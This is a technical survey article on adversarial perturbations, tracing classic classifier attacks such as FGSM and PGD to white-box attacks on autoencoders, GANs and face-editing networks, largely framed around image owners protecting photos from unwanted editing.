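# Adversarial perturbations against generative image models: from classifier attacks to attacks on image synthesis and editing

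## Adversarial perturbations in image classifiers, and the image generators they were later aimed at

An adversarial perturbation is a small, computed change to an input that makes a neural network fail. In digital pictures, the best-studied inputs, the perturbation changes pixel values by amounts too faint to notice, and a network that handled the original correctly gives a wrong output for the altered copy. Researchers found the effect in image classifiers in 2013. Over the following years, they applied the same method to networks that produce images instead of labels, including autoencoders, generative adversarial networks, diffusion models and transformer-based editors. The usual purpose also changed, and today most people who perturb pictures against generators own those pictures and want to stop strangers from editing or imitating them.

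A network receives a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as a list of 150,528 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. An ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The perturbation, δ, is a list of the same length, and the network receives x + δ in place of the image x. A budget, ε, caps the size of δ, which can be measured in several ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, so it lets a few values change a lot if the rest do not. Work on image generators mostly uses ℓ∞ and gives the budget in units of 1/255. A budget of 8/255 lets all the values change at once, each by up to 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

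### The smallest change that flips a label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the attack as a search for the smallest change that gets a classifier f to output a chosen wrong label l:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta)=l, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n .$$

The second condition only keeps the result a valid image, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so they turned the label condition into a penalty and minimised c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, l), searching for a value of c that gave the target label with little change to the image. They used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that uses the gradients from its last few steps to estimate how the function curves. Backpropagation computes the gradients, as in training, but here they are used to change the pixels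 while the network's weights stay fixed.

On AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet recognition contest the year before, the changes to pixel values averaged about 0.0065 (root mean square), less than two steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

The same paper reports the discovery of transfer, in which a perturbation computed on one network, the surrogate, also disrupts another, the target. Szegedy and colleagues trained small networks on separate portions of a set of handwritten digits, computed perturbations that fooled one network, and showed the perturbed digits to another. The target misread 5.9% of them, only a little above the roughly 2.7% error rate caused by random noise. Amplifying the perturbation raised the error rate to 43% but also made the change easier to see.

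How much an attacker needs to know about the target model depends on how well perturbations transfer between models. With white-box access, the attacker has the target's weights and can compute gradients on it directly. A black-box attacker has neither weights nor gradients, and must use a surrogate model or learn from the target's outputs in response to queries. Li, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning*, add a grey-box level between these two but acknowledge that no clear line separates the three.

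### The linear argument and the fast gradient sign method

Early explanations blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued nearly the reverse, and their argument needs only a dot product. A linear model multiplies every input value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score, w·x. For the perturbed image the score is

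$$w\cdot(x+\delta) = w\cdot x + w\cdot\delta .$$

If no value may change by more than ε, the way to raise the second term as far as possible is to push every value by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, δ = ε sign(w). Each product is then ε times the absolute weight, and the score rises by

$$w\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n ,$$

where n is the number of inputs and m the mean absolute weight. The largest change to any one value stays at ε however big the image is, while the shift in the score grows in proportion to n.

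A 224-by-224 color image has 150,528 input values, and the smallest change an ordinary image file can store in each is 1/255. If a linear classifier's weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01, changing every input by that amount in the direction that raises the score adds 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the score is a log-odds, this raises the model's confidence in a class from 5% to about 95% without visibly changing any pixel. If the signs of the changes are random instead, their effects mostly cancel. When all the weights have magnitude 0.01, the typical shift is then about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller. This is why a network's tolerance of random noise is poor evidence that it will tolerate a computed perturbation of the same size.

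A deep network has no single weight vector, but near any given image its training loss J changes roughly in line with the gradient of J with respect to the pixels. Put that gradient in the place of w and the same reasoning gives the fast gradient sign method:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

with θ the network's weights and y the correct label. It costs one backward pass, where L-BFGS needs many.

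The formula is exact for a linear classifier, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise the error rate of a logistic regression classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A maxout network, a deeper model of the time, misclassified 89.4% of perturbed digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. The budget in both cases was a quarter of the full brightness range, which would ruin a photograph, but people can still read the digits easily because they are nearly black and white. On ImageNet photographs, they demonstrated the effect on the classifier GoogLeNet with a budget of 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in the image encoding.

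Later tests have partly contradicted the linear explanation. A network built from common piecewise-linear units is exactly linear inside each of many small regions of the input space, so a researcher can trace the line from an image to its perturbed copy and find where it crosses from one region into another. If the explanation held strictly, the image and its copy would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that the network is markedly less linear along the adversarial direction than along a random one. This refutes strict local linearity, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that many small aligned changes add up to a large one. The number of crossings does not measure how much the slope changes at each, and a function made of many short linear pieces can still rise steadily. The method that came from the linear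 explanation works whether or not the explanation is correct.

The linear view also offers an explanation for transfer. If a perturbation only has to point roughly along the gradient, and networks trained for the same task end up with similar weights, then the same perturbation should fool many of them. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues gave simpler classifiers digits that had been perturbed against the maxout network. When the maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both erred, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a radial-basis network, whose units respond only near particular points. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed that shared linear behaviour explains a good part of transfer, but not necessarily all of it.

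### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

One step in one direction assumes that the gradient at the original image remains a good guide across the whole budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took many small steps instead and corrected after each. Their procedure, projected gradient descent (PGD), is the workhorse of nearly everything that follows:

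1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to every value of the image, so that the search starts somewhere inside the permitted box and not always at its centre.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, and move every value by a fixed step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Project the result back into the box: wherever a value has strayed more than ε from the original, reset it to the nearest permitted value.
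4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\,\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

(The attacker climbs the loss here. The word "descent" is right only if one thinks of the negative loss.)

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8, steps of 2 and 7 iterations in training. A pixel value of 120 may therefore end anywhere from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 123 and the gradient stays positive, it goes to 125, then 127, then 129, and the projection pulls it back to 128, where it remains.

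To test how close PGD comes to the worst perturbation within the budget, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of images. The end points were far apart, but their loss values were similar, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. This remains a conjecture, and the evidence comes from classifiers of small images.

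PGD was half of a larger proposal about training. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of a robust classifier as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the perturbation that most increases the loss for the current weights, and the outer minimisation is the defence, which finds weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. Adversarial training alternates between the two, using PGD to perturb each batch of images and then updating the weights on the perturbed images with their correct labels.

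Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a maxout network against the one-step attack, cutting its error on digits perturbed by that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step perturbations at large budgets overfit to that attack and show no resistance to PGD. Good results against a weak attack are therefore little evidence that a defence works. The same is true of protections for images, where the defender is the one adding the perturbation.

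Training against PGD itself gave better robustness but reduced accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. The attacker's access to the network also made a large difference. Under seven steps, accuracy was 50.0% when the attacker computed the perturbation on the network itself, 64.2% when the attacker used a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when the copy had been trained only on clean images. Perturbations from that last copy had almost no effect, since accuracy stayed close to the 87.3% measured on clean images.

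Classifiers have improved since then, but attacks still fool them in 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyses a catalogue of classifiers, the newest of which date from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in the catalogue gets 93.6% of clean images right, and 75.28% under attack at 8/255. The thirty ImageNet classifiers average 46.69% under attack at only 4/255.

### Measuring visible change with LPIPS

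An ℓ∞ budget is a convenient but imprecise stand-in for "too small to see". A change of 8/255 is hard to notice in foliage but visible in a clear sky. Pixel distances in general match human perception poorly. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, give blurring as the standard example, since it makes a picture look very different but changes it only slightly in ℓ2 distance.

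One study collected 484,000 human judgments on small image patches. In most trials, a person saw a patch and two distorted versions and picked the version closer to the original. In a second test, people saw two patches for a second each and said whether they were the same. Distances computed from the internal activations of image classifiers agreed with these judgments far better than older formulas for image similarity did, across several network designs. A network with random weights did much worse, so the agreement depends on training as well as architecture.

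The resulting measure is LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. To compare two images, one runs both through a classifier and records the activations at several layers. *AEROBLADE* (2024), a paper on detecting generated images, uses five layers of the network VGG16. One then scales each channel by a weight learned from the human judgments, takes the squared difference between the two images at each position, averages over positions and adds up the layers. *Optical Flow for Video Super-Resolution* (2022) writes this as

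$$D(x,x') = \sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|\,w_l\odot\big(F^{l}_{hw}(x)-F^{l}_{hw}(x')\big)\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where F^l holds the activations of layer l, which has height H_l and width W_l, and w_l holds the channel weights. Identical images score 0, and higher values mean a more visible difference.

Research on generators uses LPIPS both to check that the perturbed picture still looks like the original and to measure how much the generator's output has changed. The human judgments behind LPIPS concern patches of 64 by 64 pixels, a size the researchers chose so that people would attend to low-level appearance rather than to what the picture shows. A large LPIPS distance between two edited portraits therefore does not establish that the second edit failed. In 2014, before LPIPS existed, Goodfellow and colleagues had also pointed out that classifier activations cannot reliably represent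 human perception if two images that people cannot tell apart land in entirely different classes. LPIPS is computed from such activations. This hardly matters for blur or compression, but it might matter for a perturbation computed to disturb a network's activations.

### How the image generators work

A variational autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. In the design that Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, the encoder turns an image x into a mean μ and a spread σ. The latent, a compressed code for the image, is a random draw z = μ + σ ⊙ n, with n fresh Gaussian noise, and the decoder turns z back into an image. Training maximises

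$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards faithful reconstruction. The second penalises the code distribution q for departing from a standard Gaussian p, so that a code drawn at random also decodes to something plausible. Writing the random draw as μ + σ ⊙ n lets gradients pass from the output back through the encoder. Kingma and Welling needed these gradients for training, and an attacker can continue the backpropagation to the input pixels.

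In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator G turns random numbers into an image and a discriminator D estimates whether an image is real. The training procedure in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise log D(x) on real images and log(1 − D(G(z))) on generated ones, and adjusting the generator to lower the second quantity. "Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two networks, not to perturbations. Conditional image translation also trains a generator against a discriminator, but gives the generator an image instead of pure noise. For example, the generator can take a photograph of a face and produce the same face with different hair or a different age. A third party can tamper with this input image.

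Latent diffusion models work mainly on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, which an encoder produces. In the early versions of Stable Diffusion, the best-known open model of this type, the encoder turns a 512-by-512-pixel image into a 64-by-64 grid with four values per cell, which is 48 times fewer numbers. In training, the system mixes a known amount of noise into the latent, and a second network, the denoiser, learns to predict that noise given a text description. To generate an image, the system starts from pure noise, the denoiser removes a little at a time, and a decoder then turns the result into a picture. To edit one, the system encodes the source picture, adds enough noise to partly obscure the latent, and denoises it using the new text. The denoiser receives the source picture only through the encoder, which makes the encoder an obvious place to attack.

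Flow-based transformer editors keep the encoder and decoder but change the training objective and the network between them. The network trains on points (1 − t)z₀ + tn along the straight line from a clean latent z₀ to noise n, and learns to predict the line's direction, n − z₀. It is a transformer that splits the latent into patches, treats each patch as a token, and uses attention to combine information from all the patches and the words of the instruction. Many of these editors also append the source image's tokens to the sequence, so the network can use the source at every step, not just at the start.

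Fine-tuning on a few images is a way of using these models, not a separate architecture. A user continues training a diffusion model on a handful of pictures of one person, or of one painter's work, with the usual denoising loss, and ties the pictures to a new word. Prompts with that word then produce the person in new scenes, or new works in the painter's style. A perturbation against this use, such as those made by the artists' tool Glaze, has to disrupt the training, and the artist has to compute it before the fine-tuned weights exist.

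All of these systems are differentiable for practical purposes, so PGD works on them with little change apart from the loss. They have no label to flip, so the attacker must choose another quantity to optimize, such as the distance between the latents of the perturbed and original images.

### The image owner as attacker

In the classifier papers, the attacker acts after the network is finished, and can probe it and compute another perturbation if the first one fails. Against generators, the person who computes the perturbation is now usually the image owner, who adds it to a picture before publishing. The owner is still the attacker in the mathematics, but now acts first, before an unauthorised user runs a generator on the published file.

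Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, survey such protective uses and state the owner's task as two conditions on the published copy x̃:

$$d(x,\tilde{x}) \le \varepsilon, \qquad F\big(g(\tilde{x})\big) \ne y .$$

The protected copy must stay close to the original x, and the unwanted system F must fail to produce the output y that its user wants, whatever manipulation g the user applies first. The manipulation can be an ordinary transformation such as cropping, resizing or JPEG compression, which the user may apply without knowing that the image is protected. Owners can partly prepare for these with expectation over transformation, which optimises the average loss over randomly transformed copies. But g can also be purification, which is processing meant to remove the perturbation. The user can choose the purification method after studying the published file,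 when the owner can no longer change the user's copy.

The reversal also changes which experiments are informative. White-box access is a hard test of a classifier's security, because a classifier that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will probably withstand a weaker one. It is an easy test of a protective perturbation, since the picture's owner seldom knows which generator a stranger will use, and that generator may be released after the picture is. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat black-box transfer as the demanding level of evidence. They judge that claims of protection fail most often against opponents who know about the perturbation and adapt to it, yet most of the protections they reviewed had been tested only against opponents who adapted weakly or not at all.

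## Controlled experiments on autoencoders and image-translation networks

With no label to flip, an attack on an image generator needs a distance between images. It also needs a rule for how much distance counts as failure, since almost any change to the input alters the output a little. Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020), in *Disrupting Deepfakes*, state the problem in a form that fits most later attacks. For a generator G, a distance L and a budget ε, the attacker solves one of two problems:

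$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(G(x+\delta),\,G(x)\big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(G(x+\delta),\,r\big).$$

The maximisation pushes the output away from G(x), the generator's output for the clean input, while the minimisation pulls it towards an image r that the attacker chooses, such as a black square, another person's face or the original photograph. If r is the original photograph, a successful attack prevents the edit.

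PGD handles both problems once the new loss replaces the classification loss. Its random start becomes essential for the maximisation. At δ = 0 the two outputs are identical, so the squared distance and its gradient are both zero, which leaves PGD with no direction for its first step.

The attacker can measure L on the output image, on the latent, or on the activations of another layer. The output is what the user will see, but measuring L there requires a forward and backward pass through the whole generator at every step. An attack on the latent takes less compute because it needs only the encoder, but it depends on the decoder turning the displaced latent into a visibly different picture, which does not always happen.

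### Making an autoencoder reconstruct a different picture

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, wanted more than a damaged output. They wanted a slightly altered picture of one thing to come out as a clean picture of another. When they minimised the distance between the output and the target picture, the reconstruction only became blurred. They then turned to the latent and minimised

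$$\Delta(z_a, z_t) + C\,\|\delta\| ,$$

where z_a is the latent of the perturbed image, z_t is the latent of the target, and x + δ must remain a valid image. For ordinary autoencoders, Δ was the ℓ2 distance. For variational ones, they used the KL divergence between the two Gaussian codes, which counts a shift in the mean as larger when the spread is small.

This version of the attack sets no fixed limit on distortion and instead uses a constant, C, to control how heavily it penalizes distortion. Because there is no label flip to mark success, no single value of C is the right one. Tabacof and colleagues therefore ran the attack at 100 values of C, from 2⁻²⁰ to 2²⁰, on each of 25 pairs of pictures, and plotted distortion against similarity to the target. The pictures came from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

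Distortions as small as those that fool classifiers barely changed the reconstructions. Larger distortions brought the output closer to the target, roughly in proportion to the added distortion, until the two latents matched and further distortion brought no more gain. By tuning C by hand, Tabacof and colleagues found cases in which the input still resembled the original while the output approached the target. The variational autoencoders were slightly more resistant than the ordinary ones, and the MNIST models were much more resistant than the SVHN models.

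They then ran the same experiment on classifiers to see why those had been so much easier to fool. As the distortion grew, the probability of the wrong class rose abruptly, but its log-odds rose almost in a straight line. The abrupt rise comes from converting log-odds to probability. As the log-odds go from −6 to −2, the probability rises by less than 12 percentage points, but from −2 to 2 it rises from 12% to 88%. So the classifier attack involves the same steady trade-off as the autoencoder attack, except that a small gain near the classifier's decision threshold can change its answer. This fits the linear explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed, at least for these small networks.

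Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, gave the attack a purpose. Two people save bandwidth by sending each other latents instead of pictures. An attacker who has a copy of their autoencoder offers the sender a picture of a kitten, and the receiver's decoder turns its latent into a request for money. They tested VAEs and VAE-GANs, which are VAEs whose decoder trains against a discriminator, and compared three losses. In each case they added a penalty on the ℓ2 size of the perturbation:

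- For the classifier attack, they froze the autoencoder, trained a small classifier on its latents, and perturbed the image until that classifier gave the class they wanted.
- For the VAE-loss attack, they reused the training loss of the autoencoder but compared the output with the reconstruction of a target picture, which places the distance at the output.
- For the latent attack, they minimised the ℓ2 distance between the latent of the perturbed image and the latent of the target.

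To count successes automatically, they reconstructed the perturbed image, encoded the reconstruction and gave the new latent to the classifier. They recorded how often the predicted class differed from the original and how often it matched the target. On MNIST, the classifier attack fooled the attached classifier almost every time when the classifier received the latent of the perturbed image directly. But when the target digit was 4, the success rate after reconstruction and re-encoding was 0% for every source digit, and most of the reconstructions looked like a 5 rather than a 4.

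The other two losses worked better, though neither was best on every dataset. On SVHN, Kos and colleagues judged by eye that about 85 of 100 latent attacks produced a convincing zero, compared with about 5 of 100 VAE-loss attacks. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces that they scaled to 64 by 64 pixels, the VAE-loss attack produced better likenesses with a slightly smaller perturbation. They nevertheless say in their summary that the latent attack is consistently best. Their MNIST results are of little help in comparing the two losses, because the tables for each match to two decimal places for all ninety pairs of digits. They attribute the match to a shared target picture, but different losses are unlikely to agree so exactly, and a copied table seems more likely.

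The difference in running time is clearer. Perturbing a thousand SVHN images took 242 seconds with the latent attack and 895 seconds with the VAE-loss attack, which has to run the decoder at every step.

The perturbations were large by the standards of classifier attacks. With the latent attack, the root-mean-square change was about 27 steps on the 0-to-255 scale for MNIST and 13 for SVHN, whereas the changes that fooled AlexNet averaged less than two. The comparison is rough because a small picture has fewer values over which to spread the change, but it agrees with Tabacof and colleagues' finding that autoencoders are harder to attack. When attacking the output, Kos and colleagues got convincing faces, whereas Tabacof and colleagues got only blur. Kos and colleagues could not explain the difference because the earlier paper does not describe the exact settings of its failed attempt.

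### The spread and the slope of the encoder

A classifier has a natural safety margin at each image, the radius of the largest ball around the image in which the label stays the same. A VAE has no such margin, because every perturbation changes the reconstruction somewhat, and randomly sampling the latent changes it even when the input is unchanged.

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, define a margin that allows for both. They take as reference the reconstruction g(μ(x)), which the decoder g produces from the mean latent with no random draw. The VAE is r-robust to δ if the actual reconstruction is more likely than not to fall within distance r of that reference:

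$$P\Big(\big\|\,g\big(\mu(x+\delta)+\sigma(x)\odot n\big)-g\big(\mu(x)\big)\big\|_2\le r\Big) > \tfrac12 .$$

The margin R(x) is the ℓ2 size below which every perturbation meets this condition. Their main theorem gives a lower bound on it, accurate for small perturbations:

$$R(x)\;\ge\;\frac{\min_i\sigma_i(x)\;\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\|J(x)\|_F} .$$

σᵢ is the encoder's spread for latent value i, and p is the probability that an unperturbed reconstruction falls within r. Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations. J is the matrix of derivatives of the latent mean with respect to the pixels. Its norm ‖J‖_F, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures how steeply the encoder responds to its input.

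A perturbation shifts the mean of the latent by at most about ‖J‖_F times the perturbation's size, where J is the Jacobian of the encoder's mean. The decoder's input latents already vary at random by about σ, and it still produces an acceptable image with probability p. An adversarial shift that is small compared with σ therefore adds little to this random variation.

If the smallest spread is 0.1, ‖J‖_F is 1 and p is 0.84, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1 and the guaranteed margin is 0.1. Spread evenly over a 28-by-28-pixel digit, this is a change of 0.0036 per pixel, less than one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Doubling the spread would double the margin if p stayed the same, but a larger spread also makes the unperturbed reconstructions less reliable, and at p = 0.5 there is no guarantee. The proof assumes a worst-case decoder, so a real VAE may withstand much larger perturbations than the formula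 guarantees.

The theorem assumes that the perturbation changes the mean but not the spread. To test this assumption, Camuto and colleagues attacked 25 images on each of several VAEs, trained on MNIST, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. Most of the damage came from changes to the mean. They also found that VAEs with larger spreads and smaller derivatives usually had larger margins.

Training can encourage both properties. A β-VAE multiplies the KL term in the VAE objective by a factor β, and a related method, β-TC regularisation, penalises statistical dependence between the latent values. Researchers originally designed both methods to make each latent value represent one recognisable feature, such as hair colour. Willetts and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, used β-TC regularisation as a defence, and Camuto and colleagues report that it made the models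 more robust. However, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, successfully attacked both plain VAEs and β-VAEs. They also attacked NVAE, a deep model with many layers of latents, and produced high-quality perturbed inputs and false reconstructions.

### Face-editing networks

An autoencoder is meant to reproduce its input, so an attacker usually tries to make it output a particular wrong image. An image owner worried about face editing only wants the edit to fail. In early 2020, two groups published white-box attacks with this aim.

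Ruiz and colleagues count an attack as successful when an observer would notice that something is wrong with the output. To turn this into a number, they looked at a series of damaged outputs from StarGAN, a network that changes hair colour, gender or age in a face. They found the damage very noticeable once the L2 distance from the clean output reached 0.05, and they used that cut-off for all four networks in the study. With a budget of 0.05 and the maximisation as the objective, these were the shares of outputs over the cut-off:

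| Network and task | One gradient step | 20 gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| StarGAN, facial attributes | 100% | 100% |
| pix2pixHD, label map to street view | 96% | 100% |
| CycleGAN, zebra to horse | 21% | 100% |
| CycleGAN, photograph to Monet | 22% | 100% |
| GANimation, facial expression | 0% | 34.9% |
| GANimation, budget of 0.1 | 1.5% | 93.9% |

Ruiz and colleagues do not state the scale of the pixel values. The average absolute difference on StarGAN was 1.134, which is impossible if values run from 0 to 1, so the values probably run from −1 to 1. If so, a budget of 0.05 is about 6/255, a change that is hard to see.

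The 34.9% success rate for GANimation depends heavily on the 0.05 cut-off. The average distance on that network was 0.046, so a slightly lower cut-off could have produced a much higher rate. Nobody outside the research team judged whether 0.05 is the right cut-off for other networks.

They also compared objectives on StarGAN. The iterative attack that pushed the output away from G(x) reached an average distance of 1.574. Pushing it away from the original photograph gave 1.444, and pulling it towards a white, random or black image gave 0.694, 0.532 and 0.335. This ranking partly follows from the metric, because the first attack maximises the distance from G(x). A completely black output would ruin any edit, but it would score only the distance between the edited face and a black image.

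The same caution applies to their test of Kos and colleagues' latent attack, which they adapted to eleven layers of StarGAN in turn. Attacking the best layer gave a distance of 0.817, compared with 1.365 for an attack on the output with the same budget and number of steps (ten).

Many face editors take an instruction as well as a picture. GANimation, for example, takes settings for 80 facial muscle movements. The owner knows which picture an unauthorised user will edit but has no way of knowing whether that user will want a smile or closed eyes. With c for the instruction, Ruiz and colleagues therefore summed the loss over all of them:

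$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{c} L\big(G(x+\delta,c),\,G(x,c)\big).$$

A perturbation can be computed against a list of editing instructions in two ways. The joint version computes the gradient of the loss summed over all the instructions at every step, and the iterative version uses one instruction per step and cycles through the list. On GANimation, with 80 steps, the joint version disrupted 53.8% of edits and the iterative version 75.6%, compared with 45.7% for a perturbation computed for the wrong instruction.

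A perturbation computed for the right instruction reached only 68.7%, less than one computed as a compromise among 80 instructions. The best possible perturbation for one instruction must be at least as effective on that instruction as any compromise, so the search evidently did not find it. This is a small reason for caution about using PGD on generators, since the conjecture that it finds nearly the most effective perturbation came from work on classifiers.

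Perturbations carried over between instructions much more easily when the target was the original photograph, meaning that the edit should not happen at all. An unhindered edit changed the picture by an L2 distance of 0.0215. A perturbation computed for the wrong instruction reduced this to 0.00031, and the joint perturbation reduced it to 0.000017. The design of GANimation may explain the difference. The network outputs new colours together with a mask that marks where to apply them, and a mask close to zero cancels the edit for every instruction.

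Adversarial training protected StarGAN only partly. Ruiz and colleagues trained both its generator and discriminator on perturbed images. The average distance under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 0.981 to 0.136, but 87.6% of outputs still exceeded the cut-off.

Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2020) wrote *Disrupting Image-Translation-Based DeepFake Algorithms with Adversarial Attacks* in response to DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. They trained six image-editing models on celebrity faces: four CycleGANs that changed smiles, hair colour, baldness and glasses, and a pix2pix and a pix2pixHD model that turned black hair blond. They tested both objectives, calling them the distorting attack, which drives the output away from G(x), and the nullifying attack, which drives it towards the original photograph.

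Yeh and colleagues failed to disrupt a GAN by attacking it through its discriminator, the natural counterpart to reusing a classifier's training loss in a classifier attack. They attribute this to the generator and discriminator having adjusted to each other by the end of training, which leaves the discriminator's gradient pointing only to subtle differences between real and generated pictures. They then trained a second discriminator to tell unedited faces from edited ones. An attack using its gradient left the smile in place but covered the picture with oily, iridescent spots. Attacks based on plain distances between images worked on all six models.

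To compare the attacks, they defined a distortion score that is positive when the attack changes the output more than the input, with y and y* as the clean and disrupted outputs:

$$s_{\text{dist}}=\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{\log L(y^*-y)}{\log L(x^*-x)}-1\Big).$$

The distorting attack scored between 0.14 and 0.20 on the six models, and neither discriminator loss scored above 0.09. On a similar score for closeness to the original photograph, the nullifying attack ranked first on every model, with scores from 0.02 for smiles to 0.41 for baldness. These scores are ratios of two logarithms, so they change with the units of distance. They can rank attacks within the experiment but are of little use for comparison with results from another paper.

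The default budget was 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale, or 51/255, more than six times the usual 8/255. A perturbation that large would be plainly visible on smooth skin, so an owner could hardly use it on a portrait. Yeh and colleagues also varied the budget from 0 to 0.5 and found that the damage could change abruptly, whereas Tabacof and colleagues had found a steady trade-off in autoencoders.

### Networks that restore or restyle pictures

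Face editors are a narrow sample of image-to-image networks. In *Deep Image Destruction*, Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran white-box attacks on 16 models that colourise, deblur, denoise, enlarge or translate pictures, mostly with a budget of 8/255 and 50 steps. One attack maximised the L2 distance between the outputs for the original and perturbed images. The other reduced the variation among activations inside the network, without measuring the output.

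They scored vulnerability with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures the similarity of two images in decibels and is higher when the images differ less. Their index is the PSNR between the clean and perturbed inputs divided by the PSNR between the two outputs. For example, if every pixel value differs by 8 steps between the inputs and by 32 steps between the outputs, the PSNRs are about 30 and 18 decibels, and the index is about 1.7. Random noise gave values near 1 on all the models, meaning that the output changed about as much as the input.

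Both attacks raised the index well above 1 on most networks, and the attack on the output did more damage overall. The denoisers were the exception because they learn to remove whatever does not belong to the picture, including perturbations. Networks that colourise, deblur or enlarge images must infer detail missing from the input, and in doing so they amplify the perturbation.

GAN training made super-resolution networks more vulnerable. SRResNet and SRGAN have the same structure, but only SRGAN was trained against a discriminator, and attacks damaged its outputs more. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the sharp textures that GAN training rewards. Vulnerability also depended on the training images. Among several CycleGANs with identical designs, the one that turned apples into oranges was the least vulnerable, and the one that turned horses into zebras was the most. Turning an apple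 into an orange mostly requires recolouring red areas, which leaves little for a perturbation to disrupt.

The ranking also depended on the measure. The translation networks were more vulnerable than the enlargers by PSNR, but less vulnerable by SSIM, which compares local structure. Choi and colleagues explain that an attacked translation network tends to produce different textures, which change many pixels but look tolerable, while an attacked enlarger produces ugly noise. Pixel distance can therefore overstate how much an attack has damaged an edit.

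### GANs that start from random numbers

A basic GAN has no source image to perturb, since its input is a list of random numbers. Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019), in *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, attacked that list instead. They imagined a website that runs a generator on vectors from its visitors, and a visitor who wants it to display something offensive. They searched for the vector z that brings the output closest to a chosen picture t:

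$$\min_{z}\ d\big(t,\,G(z)\big)+\rho(z).$$

The penalty ρ keeps the average, spread and several higher moments of the numbers in z close to those of genuine random input, so that the website cannot easily reject z. This penalty replaces a perturbation budget, since the attack does not make a small change to an original.

Pasquini and colleagues used 128 target pictures of kinds absent from the training data, including faces, shoes and handwritten characters. A generator trained on CIFAR-10 with 100 input numbers reproduced them with a mean squared error of 0.0106. One with 512 input numbers reached 0.0037, a typical error of about 15 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Generators trained on coloured digits could not reproduce the targets, which the researchers link to the low variety of the training pictures. Fixing the output class in a conditional GAN increased the error but did not stop the attack.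 One family of GANs, with a residual-network design, resisted the attack even after training on varied pictures.

At least 99% of the vectors passed a statistical test for genuine random input. The test checks the values in a vector but not their order, so an attacker can hide the picture in the order. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that a website could inspect the generated picture instead.

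### Access to the weights

In all of these attacks, the researchers computed gradients on the network they were attacking, though Choi and colleagues also tried some perturbations on other networks. Success in this white-box setting proves that a perturbation within the budget exists for that network and that gradient steps can find it. If full access is not enough to disrupt a denoiser at 8/255, an owner who knows less about the network has little reason to expect better results from the same method.

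For an owner without that access, the successes are much weaker evidence. The wrong-instruction test of Ruiz and colleagues gives some idea of how much missing knowledge weakens an attack. The attacker had the exact network and its weights and lacked only the instruction, yet the share of disrupted edits fell from 68.7% to 45.7%.

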